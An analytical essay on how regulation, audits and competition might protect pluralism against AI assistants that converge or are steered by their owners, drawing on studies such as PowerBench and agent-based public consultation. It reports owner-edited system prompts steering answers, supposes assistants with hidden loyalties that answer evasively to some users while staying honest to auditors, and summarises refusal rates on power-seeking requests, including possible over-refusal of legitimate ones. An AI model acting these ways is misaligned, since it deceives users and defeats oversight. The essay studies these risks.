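The company took Italy to the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2012. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, cite the ruling for the principle that democracy requires both formal access to channels of information and "diversity of overall programme content" that reflects, as far as possible, the range of opinion in society.

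This standard fits the worry about assistants well, because ten AI companies could all be free to operate in a country and still give its citizens the same answers. If it applied to assistants, regulators would compare the assistants' answers instead of counting the companies.

A newer EU law, the European Media Freedom Act, is closer to the ordinary idea of access. Its third article, which the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom quotes, requires governments to respect people's right to "a plurality of editorially independent media content". That would help if a government tried to shut down a critical newspaper, but it doesn't directly address readers who get the newspaper's reporting only through an assistant's summary.

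### Why broadcasting rules may not transfer

Abiri and Towfigh argue that the law's usual ways of protecting pluralism won't work on generative AI. They use "epistemic subordination" for a condition in which one culture's way of understanding the world is the default and every other way is a deviation. They attribute this to how companies build models. Developers train models on internet text dominated by the majority's languages and assumptions. Training turns the text into billions of numbers that nobody can trace back to particular sources. Later tuning changes what a model writes but not its underlying knowledge.

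The law usually protects pluralism through free speech and media regulation. Free speech lets minorities speak but doesn't affect the model that helps people form and phrase their views. Media regulation applies to an editor's decisions. The American fairness doctrine, for instance, required broadcasters to present contrasting views on important public issues, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1969. Abiri and Towfigh say that generative AI has no editor whose decisions a regulator could review, so regulation must cover how models are trained, including the choice of data and the tuning methods.

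The argument is much stronger for unplanned convergence than for deliberate steering. When companies train on similar text, no single decision makes their models' answers similar. But someone at X wrote the line telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, and removing it changed the answers. Writing that line was an editorial decision, and a regulator could review it like a broadcaster's.

Abiri and Towfigh probably underestimate how much companies can do about convergence after training. The models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested included traditional values far more often when asked for a diverse set of answers, so they could already express those views but rarely did so without that prompt. A rule like the fairness doctrine could therefore require an assistant to present several positions on a contested question without requiring the company to rebuild the model, although someone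 would still have to decide which questions are contested.

Control of training would be the most dangerous power to give a government, because omissions from the training text last much longer than a change to a prompt. China's regulator already pressures companies over "questionable data sources". A law that let officials adjust the mix of training data to protect minority cultures would give a later government the means to remove its critics from the data. A safer law would support additional data and models for underrepresented groups, and give officials no say over what companies exclude. Abiri and Towfigh describe research that could help, such as a system in which a main model draws on smaller models trained by or for particular communities.

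### Prompts, audits and researchers

When a company publishes a system prompt, outsiders can test each line of it. Tsirtsis and colleagues removed X's guidelines for Grok one at a time and found that even harmless ones affected its explanations. A guideline to provide context made the explanations more neutral, while one to provide scientific studies led to more claims for or against abortion.

EU rules don't require this much openness. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign keep records about each model and its earlier versions for ten years after release. They give the information to companies that build on the model, and to the AI Office when it asks, but the code only encourages them to consider publishing it. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, so it could know about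 a suspicious change that journalists and voters don't know about.

Auditors can detect a change to an assistant's prompt without seeing the prompt, if they ask the same question often enough. Suppose an assistant calls the president's postponement of an election lawful in 10% of its answers, and in 15% after its owner edits the prompt. No ordinary user would notice the change. An auditor who collects 100 answers before the edit and 100 after it couldn't be confident of it either, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 28% of the time. With 1,000 answers each time, which an auditor could collect in an afternoon, chance would produce that gap less than 0.1% of the time.

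The auditor would need to be collecting answers already when the edit happened, so occasional audits are a poor substitute for continuous ones. Even a continuous audit could miss a change that applies only to certain people. For example, an assistant might give evasive answers to users it identifies as soldiers but honest ones to an auditor's new account.

Catching that would require data about real conversations. The DSA will let approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that other researchers will have a right to anything publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch is already using the approved-researcher rule to investigate whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites.

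A government could abuse access to conversations more easily than any other form of openness, because people tell assistants things they wouldn't post on Weibo. Researchers could work with anonymous samples, or have the company run their analysis and return only totals, but a government that wanted to find its critics would prefer the full records. Publishing system prompts carries almost no such risk, which is a good reason to require it first.

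### More providers, more views?

Competition protects against steering because a ruler has to control every important source. An honest assistant with few users could help, as Channel N did in Peru, because journalists could compare its answers with those of the assistants the ruler controls.

EU competition law may make room for more assistants. The Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Gatekeepers must let users take their data elsewhere, which would make it easier to leave an assistant that has stored years of conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI could become a gatekeeper, though the test for that is harder to meet than the one for very large search engines. A July 2026 decision under the same law may also give chatbots with search functions access to Google's search data, Search Engine Journal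 reports. That could help new companies compete, but it could also make their answers more alike if they all use Google's data to choose which pages to show.

More companies add few views if their models lean the same way, as those tested by Tsirtsis and colleagues mostly did, possibly because they had trained on much of the same internet text. Statisticians have a simple formula for the value of sources that aren't independent. If *n* assistants' errors have an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

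n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between assistants were 0.8 (an invented figure), five would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 1.25. If the correlation were 0.2, five would be equivalent to 2.8. A regulator who wanted more views would therefore gain more from one company with unusual training data than from five with the usual kind.

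Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer can't change the downloaded copies. A later owner or government therefore can't steer the people using those copies by editing a prompt. But eight of the nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested were open-weight, and they leaned much like the ninth. A downloaded copy also keeps any censorship already in the model.

A publicly funded model could be trained on different text and would have no private owner to please. It would need the protections that good public broadcasters have, such as a budget and a board that ministers can't change at will. Without them, it would be the easiest assistant for a government to capture.

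Governments can also buy AI for their own offices from several companies. This helps protect against a coup, because if one supplier's models had a hidden loyalty, they wouldn't be in every ministry. The protection is weaker if every supplier must meet the same definition of neutrality, as under the US order on AI purchasing, because the government could then give all their models the same slant. A government could instead specify the facts that every model must get right, such as what the constitution says, and let suppliers differ on the rest.

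### Developers' own rules about power

Some companies have written rules against helping people seize power, and *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. In its rules, published in January 2026, Anthropic compares its assistant to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs even if Anthropic makes the request.

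These rules address what a would-be ruler can get an assistant to do, so they don't reduce convergence. They would limit steering only if the assistant refused to mislead its users on an owner's behalf. The company that writes the rules can also change them or train a model without them.

Martorell and colleagues tested how models respond when people ask for help gaining power or reducing someone else's. They sent 12 American and 12 Chinese models 576 such requests, along with 192 control requests that models might refuse for other reasons. The requests covered settings from workplaces to governments and didn't ask for illegal or harmful methods.

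| Request | Refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| – from one individual | 13.8% |
| – from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused most often when the user wanted to take power from someone else. The average refusal rate for those requests was six points higher than the rates for the two simpler kinds of request added together, so the combination itself seems to prompt additional refusals. The models also refused more when more people would lose power, a pattern absent from the control requests. Both results are in the direction the companies' rules are meant to produce.

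The protection is much less impressive, since models gave at least some useful help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. Models' average refusal rates on all requests about power ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%, so someone refused by one model could try another. Competition therefore reduces safety here, even though it protects users from steering.

More refusals wouldn't necessarily be better, because the test doesn't distinguish legitimate from illegitimate power. An opposition candidate who wants to defeat a president is trying to take power from someone else. A citizen who wants a corrupt minister dismissed wants someone to lose power but gains none herself. If models refused all such requests, they would protect whoever already holds office. Requests about government were among those that models refused most often, though the control requests showed a similar tendency.

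A better rule would depend on how much power the user already has. The evidence that models follow such a rule is weak. When Martorell and colleagues combined all the requests about power, models refused somewhat more often as the user's existing power rose, but they could not detect this effect for any single type of request.

Both the American and the Chinese models were more willing to help people take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others, another bias that companies probably didn't intend. Models were also more likely to refuse users who presented themselves as AI agents, especially if the request concerned power. That is reassuring about AI systems seeking power, but an agent could avoid the refusal by claiming to be human.

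Martorell and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which lowered refusals in a small separate test. They also recorded only the first reply, so a persistent user might get more help. A fair test of the companies' rules would pair requests that differ only in legitimacy, such as postponing an election with and without the legislature's consent.

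### Consultation through AI agents

Governments and companies could also let the public help write the rules. Few people have time to discuss every policy, and some discussions depend on technical knowledge or confidential information. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) propose giving each person an AI agent that interviews them and then argues for their views in a discussion with other people's agents. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind.

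An experiment had 746 Americans each try three methods of helping to divide a budget among four priorities for AI policy. In one, an agent spoke for them in a discussion. In another, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents playing other citizens. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. The agents closed about half the gap between the single AI and joining the discussion on this scale, 68% on a longer questionnaire and 82% on fairness. But no one in the study took part in a discussion with other humans, so the results can't show how agents compare with an ordinary citizens' assembly. When asked to imagine that comparison, participants split evenly.

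Some agents were too agreeable. One participant said, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, agents achieved more of their goals when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Agents based on Claude had more influence than the others, and those based on Mistral had less. People who know how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better one, could therefore gain influence in a process meant to treat everyone equally. Eighty percent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

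A deeper objection is that simulated citizens can't dissent. Before recruiting people, Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents represented invented citizens and drafted rules for groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended as early as possible because the agents already agreed. To force a conflict, the researchers switched the task to dividing a budget, where more money for one priority means less for another. They also cite earlier work in which agents assigned political positions drifted toward their model's default views during a debate.

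Better instructions might produce agents that argue longer, but their disagreement still wouldn't threaten anyone in power. Officials in Leipzig had to take 70,000 protesters seriously because they could come back the next Monday in larger numbers. A simulated citizen can't march, strike, vote or refuse an order. A government could run a million simulated discussions and announce that the public agrees with it, and no participant would remember having disagreed.

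Agents that represent real people are less open to this abuse, because those people can read the result and reject it. The organizers could give each participant a vote on the final text and publish the objections alongside it. That works only where people can speak freely, because an agent can represent only the views a person dares to tell it.
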